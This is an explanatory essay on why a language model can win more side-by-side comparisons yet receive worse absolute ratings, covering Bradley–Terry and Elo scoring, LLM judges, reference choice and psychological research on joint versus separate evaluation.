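# Why a language model can win more side-by-side comparisons and still be rated worse

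## Comparing two answers and rating one answer

Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT need to know whether each new version is better than the last. Many requests have no single correct answer, so developers rely on judges, who may be people or other language models. A judge can pick the better of two answers to the same request (a pairwise comparison) or score one answer on a fixed scale (an absolute rating). The two methods sometimes favour different versions.

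Suppose a company sends 100 requests to the old and the new version of its assistant. Judges who see the answers side by side prefer the new version on 60 requests and the old version on 40. Other judges then read all 200 answers one at a time and mark each as acceptable or unacceptable. They accept 85 of the old version's answers and 75 of the new version's. Both results can be correct, because the new version may have improved slightly on many requests and failed badly on a few.

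These figures are invented, but *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. Eight language models did the same tasks with and without a persona, such as an instruction to answer as a cardiologist. In side-by-side comparisons that each judged a single quality, the answers with a persona won on expert depth and on procedure. A program also checked whether the answers obeyed explicit instructions, such as a word count or a ban on commas. Adding the persona lowered accuracy on this check by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models. Unlike the invented case, the study changed the prompt rather than the model, and its comparisons covered particular qualities, while the company's judges chose the better answer overall.

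### How a comparison works

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes how to use a language model as a judge of other models' answers. The judge receives a user's question and two answers, labelled A and B. Its instructions tell it to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. It writes a short explanation, then gives a verdict of A, B or a tie. Only the verdict is counted, so a win for A could mean that A was excellent and B was good, or that A was poor and B was worse.

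The order of the answers can sway the judge. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of similar answers and then swapped their order, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases, and the two other judges they tried were less consistent. They therefore ran each comparison in both orders, counted a win only when the same answer won both times, and called everything else a tie.

People can do the same job, at greater expense. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of models on tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in the relevant occupation read a request and its reference files, then ranked unlabelled pieces of work from models and a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model produced three pieces of work for each of 220 tasks, and three experts graded each piece, making nine comparisons per task. On each task, every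 model was compared against the same professional's work.

The simplest summary of such verdicts is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins against a named opponent. An evaluator can count a tie as half a win, count it as a full win, or leave it out, and the choice can change the win rate considerably. The best model in *GDPval*, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 47.6% with ties counted as wins. In its cost analysis, *GDPval* defines win rate to include only the cases where the expert rated the model's work as better.

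An evaluator comparing several models without a fixed reference can pair every output with every other. *EvalAssist* (2025), which presents a tool for evaluation with AI judges, ranks outputs by their win rate across all these pairs. Ten outputs make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190.

### From wins to a strength score

A 60% win rate against a strong opponent indicates a better model than the same rate against a weak one. To put many language models on one scale, evaluators use a statistical method that turns wins and losses into a strength score for each.

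The idea goes back to *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), in which the psychologist Louis Thurstone considered how people compare things like specimens of handwriting. He assumed that the impression a specimen makes varies around a typical value from one occasion to the next, and that the observer prefers whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at the time. The closer two specimens are in quality, the more often the verdict changes, so the distance between them can be estimated from the share of verdicts each one wins. In the simplest version of Thurstone's law, a specimen that wins 76% of the time lies above its rival by about one standard deviation of the impressions that a single specimen makes.

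The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a closely related model in 1952. As Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, later explained, his interest came from taste tests, where no natural measuring scale exists. The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive strength, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If sA and sB stand for the logarithms of those strengths, the formula becomes:

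P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

When the scores are equal, the exponential equals 1 and A's chance is one half. As A's lead grows, the exponential shrinks towards 0 and A's chance approaches 1. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) credit the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with finding the model first, in a 1928 paper on chess. They also note that the model usually gives results very similar to Thurstone's.

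Chess players know a rescaled version as the Elo score, after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(RA − RB)/400))

The new assistant in the opening example won 60 comparisons and lost 40, so its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1. Its Bradley–Terry lead is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so its Elo lead is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of 1.5, about 70 points. The Elo formula converts a 70-point lead back to a 60% chance of winning.

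With more than two competitors, a computer looks for the scores that make the observed wins and losses most probable. The model can then rank competitors that never met, because odds multiply in the model. If A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A should beat C at 6 to 1. Real preferences may not follow this rule. Bradley reported that the model usually fitted data from food and consumer testing well, and that when it did not, one item often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

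A single score can also hide disagreement among the judges. In an example from the 1952 paper, two tasters compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets, and each taster made 15 choices. The first taster chose the first diet once, and the second chose it seven times. Because the tasters disagreed, their pooled choices gave no good evidence that the diets differed.

Both formulas contain only differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every model on an Elo list changes no prediction. Thurstone called the origin of his scale arbitrary and suggested using one of the specimens as zero. No point on such a scale marks where an answer becomes good enough, and the list would look the same if every model got worse but their chances against one another did not change.

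### How a rating works

For an absolute rating, Zheng and colleagues gave the AI judge one question and one answer, with no other model's answer for comparison. The instructions listed the same qualities as before, and the judge finished by giving a score from 1 to 10.

An evaluator with a hundred ratings still has to reduce them to one number per model. This is usually the mean, but it can also be the acceptability rate, the share of answers that meet a stated minimum standard. The two measures can rank models differently even when they use the same ratings. Suppose one model's five answers all score 6, while another's score 10, 10, 4, 4 and 4. The second model has the higher mean, 6.4 against 6. But if an answer needs at least a 5 to be usable, all of the first model's answers pass and only two of the second's do. The mean lets excellent answers make up for bad ones, which is reasonable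 if the user can pick the best of several answers, but much less so if each answer goes to a different patient.

### Rank and standard

Educational researchers have long distinguished between norm-referenced scores, which compare a person with others who took the test, and criterion-referenced scores, which compare a person with a stated standard. Class rank is norm-referenced. A student who comes third out of thirty has done better than 27 others, but may or may not be able to do algebra. If the whole class improves equally, the student still comes third. A driving test is criterion-referenced because the examiner passes everyone who drives safely enough, whether that is all of the day's candidates or none of them.

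The psychologist Robert Glaser introduced the term "criterion-referenced" in 1963. The measurement specialist James Popham told the story in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (ASCD, 2014). During the Second World War, Glaser had tested bomber-crew trainees by comparing them with earlier trainees, which suited the military's need to pick the best applicants for limited places. He later worked on teaching materials that brought almost every student close to a perfect score. Ranking those students made little sense, and what mattered was whether they had learned the material.

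Popham insisted that the label describes how a score is interpreted, not the test itself. If a student spells 90% of the words correctly on a test drawn from a list of 250 hard words, a teacher can conclude that the student has mastered about 90% of the list. The same result might also put the student at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how the other students did.

Glaser's definition was unclear. Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, pointed out that Glaser wrote of measures that "depend on an absolute standard of quality", but also of describing the behaviour that each level of achievement represents. Some later specialists took a criterion to be a pass mark, and others a body of skill or knowledge. Popham favoured the second reading. An acceptability rate for an assistant needs both, because someone has to write down what a good answer contains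 and how much of it is enough.

A win rate is norm-referenced because it scores a model relative to an opponent, just as a norm-referenced test scores a student relative to other students. Using the same opponent in every evaluation makes the win rate more stable, but its meaning still depends on how good that opponent was.

Many absolute ratings are not criterion-referenced. The MT-Bench judge is instructed to give a number from 1 to 10 but is not told what a 5 or an 8 means, so it has to use its own standard. Zheng and colleagues expected such scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changed. Setting 7 as the pass mark does not help, because the quality required for a 7 is still undefined.

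In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the judge receives a conversation and an item from a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, and must answer "true" only if the response meets everything in that item. Ji and colleagues likewise had an AI judge mark checklist items as pass or fail, then converted the pass rate into a score from 1 to 5. That score looks like a bare rating out of 10, but a reader can trace it back to particular requirements. The judge may still apply those requirements wrongly, and the list may omit something important.

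### Why evaluators use both

Judges don't need to agree on a scale to compare two answers. A strict judge may give an answer a 5 and a lenient one may give it an 8, but they can still agree on which of two answers is better. Comparisons can also separate answers that would receive the same rating. Zheng and colleagues identified a weakness of single-answer grading, which is that it may miss subtle differences between a particular pair.

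It is harder to know whether a small difference that shows up in comparisons is real. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two AI judges assess pairs of good answers to 29 questions. Each judge compared every pair 50 times and rated every answer 50 times, from 1 to 10. The two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4, and the typical gap within a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The judges still picked winners, but on average 13.6% of verdicts went against the same judge's majority verdict on that pair, and one judge favoured the answer it saw first on 21 of the 29 questions.

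Yagubyan concluded that a comparison can produce a winner even when the difference between the answers is weak or nonexistent. This is probably part of the explanation, since the position of the answers affected the verdicts. But the verdicts were much more consistent than chance would produce, and ratings that average above 9 on a ten-point scale leave little room for a better answer to score higher. Some of the preferences may have reflected real differences that the ratings couldn't show.

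Crowding at the top of a scale is also a reason to prefer win rates for testing strong models. Patwardhan and colleagues list the lack of an upper limit among the advantages of *GDPval*, since evaluators can replace the human professional with ever stronger models as opponents. Glaser faced the same crowding but drew the opposite conclusion, because he wanted to know whether students had learned enough and cared little about how they ranked. A win rate of 50% also represents a different level of work each time the opponent changes.

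Ratings are the better tool when someone has to decide whether to use an answer at all. OpenAI's researchers asked other experts how serious the failures were in work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human professional's. The most common verdict, at a little under half, was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in another 23% the new expert thought the model's work was better after all. Much of the losing work was therefore usable. The researchers did not check the model's wins in the same way, and work that beats a professional's poor effort can still be unfit to use, so *GDPval* does not give an acceptability rate for GPT-5's work as a whole.

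## How a model can win more comparisons and be acceptable less often

Suppose a judge accurately scores every answer from 1 to 10. On 100 prompts, the old model's answers all score 7, while the new model's answers score 8 on 70 prompts and 3 on the other 30. When the judge compares the answers in pairs, the new model wins 70% of the time, a lead of about 147 Elo points. Yet its mean score is 6.5, against 7 for the old model. If an answer must score at least 6 to be acceptable, the acceptability rate falls from 100% to 70%.

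Both results follow from the same 200 scores, so the judge has been consistent. A developer who looked only at the win rate would release the new model, and 30% of its answers would be unusable.

### Small wins and large losses

A verdict doesn't reflect the size of a win, so seventy gains of one point outweigh thirty losses of four points. The win rate would also be 70% if the new model scored 10 on 70 prompts and 6 on the other 30, but its mean score would then be 8.8 and every answer would be usable.

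In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give an example with higher stakes. One model wins two prompts out of three through small improvements, such as better spelling and style, while the other wins the third by correcting a dangerous medical error. They value the correction at 100 and each small improvement at 0.2, so the second model is far more useful even though it loses most of the comparisons. They also prove that no training method that learns only from better-or-worse verdicts can always find the model its developer would prefer. Two developers who agree on the better answer to each prompt would give the same verdicts even if they disagreed about which prompts matter most.

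The Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of a difference from how often one side wins. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and accurate health advice to dangerous advice. Both improvements would win almost every time, so the model would treat them as equally large. To measure size directly, the researchers asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 replies. The values differed widely between improvements that a win rate would each count as one win. Replacing a bare error code with an explanation of data structures was valued at 6.34, while replacing a chatty definition of the nuclear family with a more formal and informative one was valued at 0.13. Nobody had to pay, so the exact values deserve little weight.

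Some evaluators record how large each win is but ignore it when they calculate scores. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had AI judges mark each win as slight or clear, but counted both equally in win rates and Bradley–Terry scores. In a simulation, keeping the distinction reduced the number of prompts needed to detect a small difference between two models from 1,143 to about 930.

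### The missing zero point

A model's win rate can also rise because its opponent got worse. Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on differences between scores, so no number of comparisons can show whether the whole group of models is good or bad. *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (Böckenholt, 2004) describes this as a problem that all comparative methods share.

The zero point in published scores is only a convention. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) gives two common choices, making all the scores add up to zero or setting one chosen competitor at zero. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends the first because it minimises the total variance of the estimated scores. That choice is statistically sound, but it makes zero the average of whichever models are on the list, so adding a very weak model raises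 the other models' scores even though their answers haven't changed.

An acceptability rate needs a zero that means something. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, obtain one by letting people reject all the answers on offer. Rejection then acts like an extra competitor, and its strength is the bar that an answer has to clear. If s is the answer's score, the formula is:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − bar)))

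An answer exactly at the bar has a 50% chance of being acceptable. Rho and Lee let the bar vary with the prompt, since people tolerate small errors more readily in creative writing than in factual answers. In their experiment on film-review sentiment, a system that could withhold answers below the bar let through 70% fewer unacceptable answers than one that always returned the top-ranked answer.

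The table shows the results of this formula and the Bradley–Terry formula for an invented model A, with one score per model and one bar for all prompts.

| Situation | A's score | Opponent's score | Bar | A's win rate | A's acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0 | 1.0 (rival) | 0 | 50% | 73% |
| A gets worse, its rival gets much worse | 0.5 | −0.5 (rival) | 0 | 73% | 62% |
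| A improves, the bar rises | 1.5 | 1.0 (A's old version) | 1 | 62% | 62% |

When both models get worse, A wins more often because its lead over the rival has grown from 0 to 1 point, but fewer of its answers are acceptable. When A improves, it beats its old version 62% of the time, but its acceptability falls because the standard for an acceptable answer has risen by one point and A has improved by only half a point. The standard may have risen because users became used to better answers or because the company gave its raters stricter instructions.

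Acceptability falls from 73% to 62% in both cases, so a developer who sees only the ratings can't tell whether the model got worse or the raters got stricter. Comparing A with its old version would help, since A would win only 38% of those comparisons if it had got worse.

### Different prompts and different opponents

The two scores may also diverge because the evaluator used different prompts for each. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. About 74% of the variance in the scores was between prompts, and the rest was between answers to the same prompt. A harder set of prompts can therefore lower a model's ratings even if the model has not changed. Comparisons are less affected, because a hard prompt usually makes both answers worse. All the answers came from closely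 related Llama models, so prompts would probably account for a smaller share of the variance in a test of more varied models.

The choice of opponent can determine whether a win rate rises or falls, even when both versions face the same one. In the opening example, if the reference answer deserves 7.5 on every prompt, the old model never wins and the new one wins 70% of the time. If the reference deserves 6.5, the old model always wins, so the win rate falls from 100% to 70% with the new model. A reference of constant quality works like a fixed pass mark. Real references are better on some prompts than on others, so their pass mark varies.

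*The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the choice of reference matters when people are the judges. It used 55,000 public votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Chatbot Arena's standard ranking comes from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to votes on many different pairs. The researchers instead ranked the models by their win rates against a single reference, using ten references in turn. Kendall's tau between the rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.40 to 0.58. At 0.40, two rankings disagree about roughly three in ten pairs of models.

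Part of the disagreement must come from sampling error, since each single-reference ranking used only a small share of the votes. But the reference with the most votes, a version of GPT-4, gave the worst match. It was also the standard reference in AlpacaEval, a popular automatic test.

Xu and colleagues also give scores from WildBench, a test in which an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of three reference models. Gemini 1.5 Flash led Llama 3 70B by about 7 points when the reference was GPT-4 Turbo. It trailed Llama 3 by about 3 points when the reference was Claude 3 Haiku and by about 6 when it was Llama 2 70B, both weaker models. This could happen if Gemini wrote excellent answers more often and Llama 3 wrote poor ones less often, though the scores alone don't prove it.

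A reference can also be too strong or too weak to separate the models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried 22 models as references on 750 prompts, with five AI judges and about 866,000 comparisons. OpenAI's o3 beat every other model on about 500 prompts, so with o3 as the reference, those prompts couldn't help rank the others. Mid-ranked references generally produced rankings closer to the one based on all possible pairs. Switching from the worst reference to the best raised the correlation with human rankings by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge, compared with 0.18 for switching from the worst judge to the best. The researchers recommend a mediocre reference for ranking a large group of models, although beating one is weak evidence that an answer is usable.

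*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that AI judges can prefer model A to B, B to C and C to A, so the ranking depends on which model is the reference. The same cycle can occur even when the judge is consistent. Suppose A scores 6, 7 and 8 on three prompts, B scores 8, 6 and 7, and C scores 7, 8 and 6. A beats B on two prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. All three have the same mean score and the same acceptability rate at any pass mark, yet A appears better than C when B is the reference. Comparing every model with every other, as the study recommends, would show that the three are equal.

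### Coarse scales

Landesberg used the same GPT-5 judge to score the answers in 7,000 pairs separately and to compare them directly, to see how often ratings hide a difference that a direct comparison reveals. The two scores were equal in 59.8% of pairs, but the judge declared a tie in only 3.9% of the direct comparisons. It could give any score from 0 to 100, but in the main test it used only about 20 different values.

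In 3,662 pairs, the judge gave both answers the same score, but reference scores supplied with the data favoured one. Direct comparison picked the favoured answer 78.5% of the time, so most of the extra verdicts were not guesses. Accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. Yagubyan worked with answers whose ratings showed no statistically significant difference overall, so chance probably played a larger part in the verdicts on them.

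Rounding can hide small improvements, and it can also make the mean rating fall while the win rate rises. Suppose the old model's answers deserve 7.1 on all 100 prompts, and the new model's deserve 7.4 on 80 prompts and 6.4 on the other 20. The new model wins 80% of comparisons, and its true mean is higher, at 7.2. If raters must round to whole numbers, they give every old answer a 7, but they give 80 of the new answers a 7 and 20 a 6. The recorded mean falls from 7.0 to 6.8.

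In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) blame coarse five-point scales for much of the conflict they found between ratings and comparisons. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 23.32% of pairs conflicted. They counted a conflict when the lower-rated answer won the comparison, when two answers had equal ratings but one won, or when the ratings differed but the comparison was a tie. Their method, which uses a finer scale and averages over the scores the judge might have given, reduced the figure to 14.89%.

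### Judges with different priorities

Comparisons and ratings often come from different people. If ordinary users compare the answers and care most about tone, while specialists rate them and care most about accuracy, a friendlier but less accurate model will win more comparisons and get lower ratings. Even the same person may weigh qualities differently when comparing two answers than when rating one alone, as psychologists have found with other kinds of choices.

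When users disagree, a model's win rate can also diverge from its average benefit to them. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) analyse a population in which each user gets a value between 0 and 1 from each model and chooses between models according to a personal Bradley–Terry formula. Comparisons understate strong preferences because a user who cares a great deal can only choose the same model nearly every time.

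For example, suppose 18% of users value model A at 1 and model B at 0, while the other 82% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. If the formula's parameter for how strongly values affect choices is 5, the first group chooses A about 99% of the time and the second chooses B about 62% of the time. B wins 51% of all comparisons, although its average value to users is 0.08 and A's is 0.18.

Gölz and colleagues warn that the top model on Chatbot Arena could therefore be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked model. The ranking also depends on which models are compared with each other, and the site shows new and highly ranked models more often. Their mathematical results describe the worst case, and they did not measure how large the problem is on the site.

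### When the scores must agree

A new model cannot win more comparisons and be acceptable less often if its answer is at least as good as the old model's on every prompt and the judges, prompts and pass mark stay the same. It then cannot lose a comparison, its mean rating cannot fall, and no acceptable answer can become unacceptable. Win rate and acceptability must also move together if a single Bradley–Terry score describes each model well and the pass mark and opponent stay the same, because a higher score then raises both.

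Few new models improve on every prompt. In *A new stochastic dominance criterion for dependent random variables with applications*, Belzunce and Martínez-Riquelme (2026) propose a weaker condition for paired data, such as the returns on two investments. Applied to models, the condition is that, for any given margin, the new model wins by more than that margin at least as often as the old one does. A new model that meets it has at least as many wins as losses and a mean score at least as high as the old model's. The opening example fails the condition because the new model never wins by more than one point, while the old one wins by four on 30 prompts. The condition holds whenever the score differences are normally distributed with a mean that favours the new model.

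A model can win most comparisons and have a higher mean score, yet give fewer acceptable responses. Suppose the old model scores 7 on 60 prompts and 6 on the other 40, while the new one scores 9 on the same 60 and 5 on the other 40. The new model wins 60% of comparisons, and the mean rises from 6.6 to 7.4. If a response must score at least 6 to be acceptable, the share of acceptable responses falls from 100% to 60%.

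A developer who wants to be sure that acceptability will not fall, whatever the pass mark, has to check that the new model's share of answers above each point on the scale is at least as large as the old model's. If it is, the mean will not fall either, but the new model may still lose most comparisons. Suppose the old model scores 6, 7 and 8 on three prompts and the new one scores 9, 6 and 7. The new model passes the check, because its scores in order are 6, 7 and 9, but the old model wins on two of the three prompts. *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and generalized Stochastic Precedence* (2013) notes that such cases can arise when two quantities are dependent, as two models' scores usually are when they answer the same prompts.

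Medical statisticians call a similar conflict Hand's paradox. They can compare two treatments by how often the same patient would do better on the first than on the second, or by how often a random patient on the first does better than a random patient on the second. *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026) explains that these two comparisons may favour opposite treatments. They are sure to agree only under strong assumptions, for instance that the treatment changes every patient's result by the same amount.

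## How people judge options seen together and options seen alone

Psychologists have found that seeing a second option often changes a person's opinion of the first. Most of the conflicts described so far could arise without this effect. Psychologists call judging options side by side joint evaluation, and judging each option alone separate evaluation. In many experiments, the option people prefer in joint evaluation does worse in separate evaluation.

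### The two dictionaries

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee asked 116 students in Chicago to imagine that they were studying music and wanted a second-hand music dictionary, for which they planned to pay between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 20,000 entries and a torn cover but was otherwise like new. The other had 10,000 entries and no defects. Hsee divided the students at random into three groups. One group read about both dictionaries and named the most they would pay for each. Each of the other groups read about only one, which they were to imagine was the only music dictionary in the shop. The website Read the Sequences gives the average prices:

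| | 20,000 entries, torn cover | 10,000 entries, like new |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both | $27 | $19 |
| Students who saw one | $20 | $24 |

The $8 gap among students who saw both is very unlikely to be due to chance. The $4 gap between the other two groups is less certain, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. But the change in preference from joint to separate evaluation was highly statistically significant.

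All three groups named prices, so the reversal must have come from what they saw. When an evaluator compares a win rate with a mean rating, the judges have usually seen different material and also given a different kind of verdict. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999), a review of the field, describes a 1992 experiment that comes closer to that situation. Participants imagined settling a dispute over money with a neighbour. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each side $500. When participants compared the two, 75% found the $600 settlement more acceptable. When they rated settlements one at a time for acceptability, 71% rated the equal split higher.

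Asking people to rate options instead of choosing between them can be enough to reverse which option they favour. The review also covers a study in which everyone saw the same products together, but some people chose one and others rated how likely they were to buy each. Those who chose favoured cheaper products, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave oven, while those who rated favoured more expensive ones, such as a $179 Panasonic. A language model's win rate and mean rating could therefore conflict even if the judges always saw both answers together.

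### Why a comparison changes the verdict

Hsee's explanation, the evaluability hypothesis, is that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect. A student who sees only one dictionary therefore judges it mainly by its cover. When the student sees both, it becomes clear that one has twice as many entries, so the number of entries now affects how much the student would pay. The comparison has little effect on how the student judges the covers, because they were already easy to judge. If the student cares enough about the number of entries, the preference reverses.

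The hypothesis also predicts that, in a reversal, the option that does better in joint evaluation should be the one with more of the quality that is hard to judge alone. Hsee tested this by asking 112 students what salary they would offer a programmer to work in a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw only one candidate also rated how clearly they understood what each figure meant, on a scale from 1 to 4. They rated their understanding at 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programs.

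As predicted, students who saw both candidates offered more to the experienced one, $33,200 compared with $31,200 for the one with better grades. Among students who saw only one candidate, those who saw the experienced one offered $26,800, and those who saw the one with better grades offered $32,700.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that changed what people knew but kept the options the same. Hsee asked 202 students to price two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a distortion of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. All the students learned that lower distortion meant better sound. Those who saw both players offered more for the one with better sound ($228 against $204), while those who saw only one offered more for the one with greater capacity ($256 against $212). Hsee then told other students that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002% to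 0.012%. The reversal disappeared, because students who saw only one player now also offered more for better sound ($222 against $177).

Hsee and colleagues measured how much knowing the average or range of scores affects people's ratings of an applicant seen alone. They asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential to succeed at university, from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score from an unfamiliar exam. Some were told nothing about the usual scores, some were told that the average was 1,250, and others were told that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400.

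| What students knew about the exam | Score of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average score | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The lowest and highest scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students who knew nothing about the exam gave the best and worst possible scores nearly the same rating. Those who knew only the average distinguished good scores from bad ones but rated scores within each group similarly. The students lacked a way to tell where a score belonged on the rating scale. A finer scale would not have helped, because all the students already had 11 points to choose from.

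The hypothesis suggests where reversals are likely with language-model answers, and researchers have since tested judges of such answers directly. A patient reading one answer about a medicine can tell that it is clear and polite, but may not know that it omits a dangerous interaction with another drug. If a second answer mentions the interaction, the patient can see what the first one lacks. The second answer could then win the comparison even if the first gets better ratings when each is read alone. Giving raters a rubric would make completeness easier to judge, much as giving the range of distortion figures did for sound quality.

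### How general the effect is

In the examples so far, each option was better in one respect, but Hsee (1998) found reversals even when one option was better overall. Students imagined buying ice cream on a beach. One seller put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, and another put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup so that it overflowed. Students who saw both servings would pay more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one serving, those shown the smaller, overflowing one would pay more. In another experiment, when people saw only one set of dishes, they offered more for a set of 24 intact pieces than for a set of 40 with 9 broken, although the larger set contained everything in the smaller one plus seven more intact pieces.

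Reversals also occur between unrelated things. Hsee and colleagues describe a study in which people rated a cancer that affects the elderly as a more important problem than cyanide fishing on coral reefs when they saw the two together. When they saw only one, they rated cyanide fishing as more important. The suggested reason is that people judge an isolated problem against others of its kind, and cyanide fishing is serious for an environmental problem, while this cancer seems minor for a health problem. People rating one AI answer at a time might similarly compare a poem with other poems and a legal summary with other legal summaries.

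Another possible explanation for the result in the dispute with the neighbour is that people wanted equal treatment but felt they should take the larger sum. Max Bazerman, who worked on the original experiment, proposed with colleagues that people are freer to follow what they want when they evaluate options separately. The 1999 review accepts this as a possible explanation for choices between money and fairness. The explanation is harder to apply to the programmers, since neither good grades nor experience is obviously what an employer "should" value. It also doesn't explain why telling people the range of distortion figures removed the reversal for CD players.

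Older theories explain inconsistent choices by the kind of judgment people are asked to make. One holds that people give more weight to information that matches the scale they are using, so sums of money count for more when they name a price. Another holds that the most important quality counts for more when people choose between options than when they adjust one option to match another. Neither theory can explain a reversal of preference when everyone names a price, but either could contribute to one when some people choose and others rate.

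Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, replicated three of the 1998 experiments with 403 people. In all three, people again gave higher ratings to the option with less when they saw it alone, by between 0.32 and 0.99 standard deviations. But when people saw both options together, their preference for the one with more was weaker, at 0.33 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.09 in another, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

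*Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk at a SIPS psychology conference, argued that this pattern may count against the proposed mechanism. If comparison makes quantity easy to judge, people who see both options should clearly prefer the one with more. However, the replication did not include the CD player experiment, which tested the mechanism more directly by supplying the missing information.

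### Which judgment to trust

Joint evaluation gives the judge more information, and Hsee and colleagues consider it better in most cases. They point to the ice cream and dishes examples, where people who saw one option at a time offered more for the inferior one. They also cite a study in which people described past decisions that had turned out well or badly. The clearest difference was that people had more often considered alternatives before the decisions that turned out well.

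They argue for separate evaluation because of what happens after the choice. Suppose a shop sells two pairs of loudspeakers at the same price, one attractive and the other ugly but with slightly better sound. A customer who listens to both notices the difference and buys the ugly pair. At home, the customer has nothing to compare them with and doesn't notice the better sound, but still has to look at them.

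Hsee and Zhang tried to measure how much a comparison exaggerates such differences in *Distinction Bias* (2004). They asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems on campus. Students who considered several outcomes together predicted, on average, a happiness of 3.34 out of 9 if 80 people bought the book, 6.26 if 160 did and 8.54 if 240 did. Other students each considered only one outcome, and their averages were 7.14, 7.57 and 7.86. Comparing the outcomes widened the gap between selling 80 books and selling 240 from 0.72 points to 5.20.

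Hsee and Zhang expected comparison to exaggerate differences mainly when both outcomes are good or both are bad. Selling no books, by contrast, is disappointing even to someone who hasn't thought about selling 80, so people should notice the difference between selling none and selling 80 without a comparison. By the same reasoning, a comparison could make a small difference between two good AI answers seem important, while a user would recognise an answer that had completely failed without comparing it to another.

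In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (2021), Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of the experiments with 824 people. They reproduced the poem result but did not consistently find exaggeration in the other experiment, in which people copied positive or negative words. Hsee and Zhang had designed that experiment to test real experiences, while the poetry sales were imaginary. The evidence that comparisons mislead people about what they will enjoy is therefore weaker than the evidence that comparisons change their predictions.

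In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018) rejects the idea that more information makes joint evaluation more reliable. People judging one option may ignore something important because they can't tell how good it is, but comparing two options may lead them to give too much weight to a difference because it is easy to see. Sunstein warns that sellers can exploit both weaknesses. According to a passage quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2018), a seller facing a comparison should offer an easy contrast on something that seems important, "whether or not the difference along that dimension matters to experience". Developers competing for side-by-side votes have a similar incentive to improve whatever readers can compare at a glance.

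A post on the blog Marginal Revolution (2018) disagrees with Sunstein about what to do. Its author would rather have full information and decide what matters, but accepts that the obvious verdict on the dictionaries could be wrong. A dictionary with 20,000 entries is heavier and slower to search, and the extra entries may be useless most of the time. None of the dictionary experiments tested which dictionary served its owner better, so they can't show whether the higher price in joint evaluation was a mistake.

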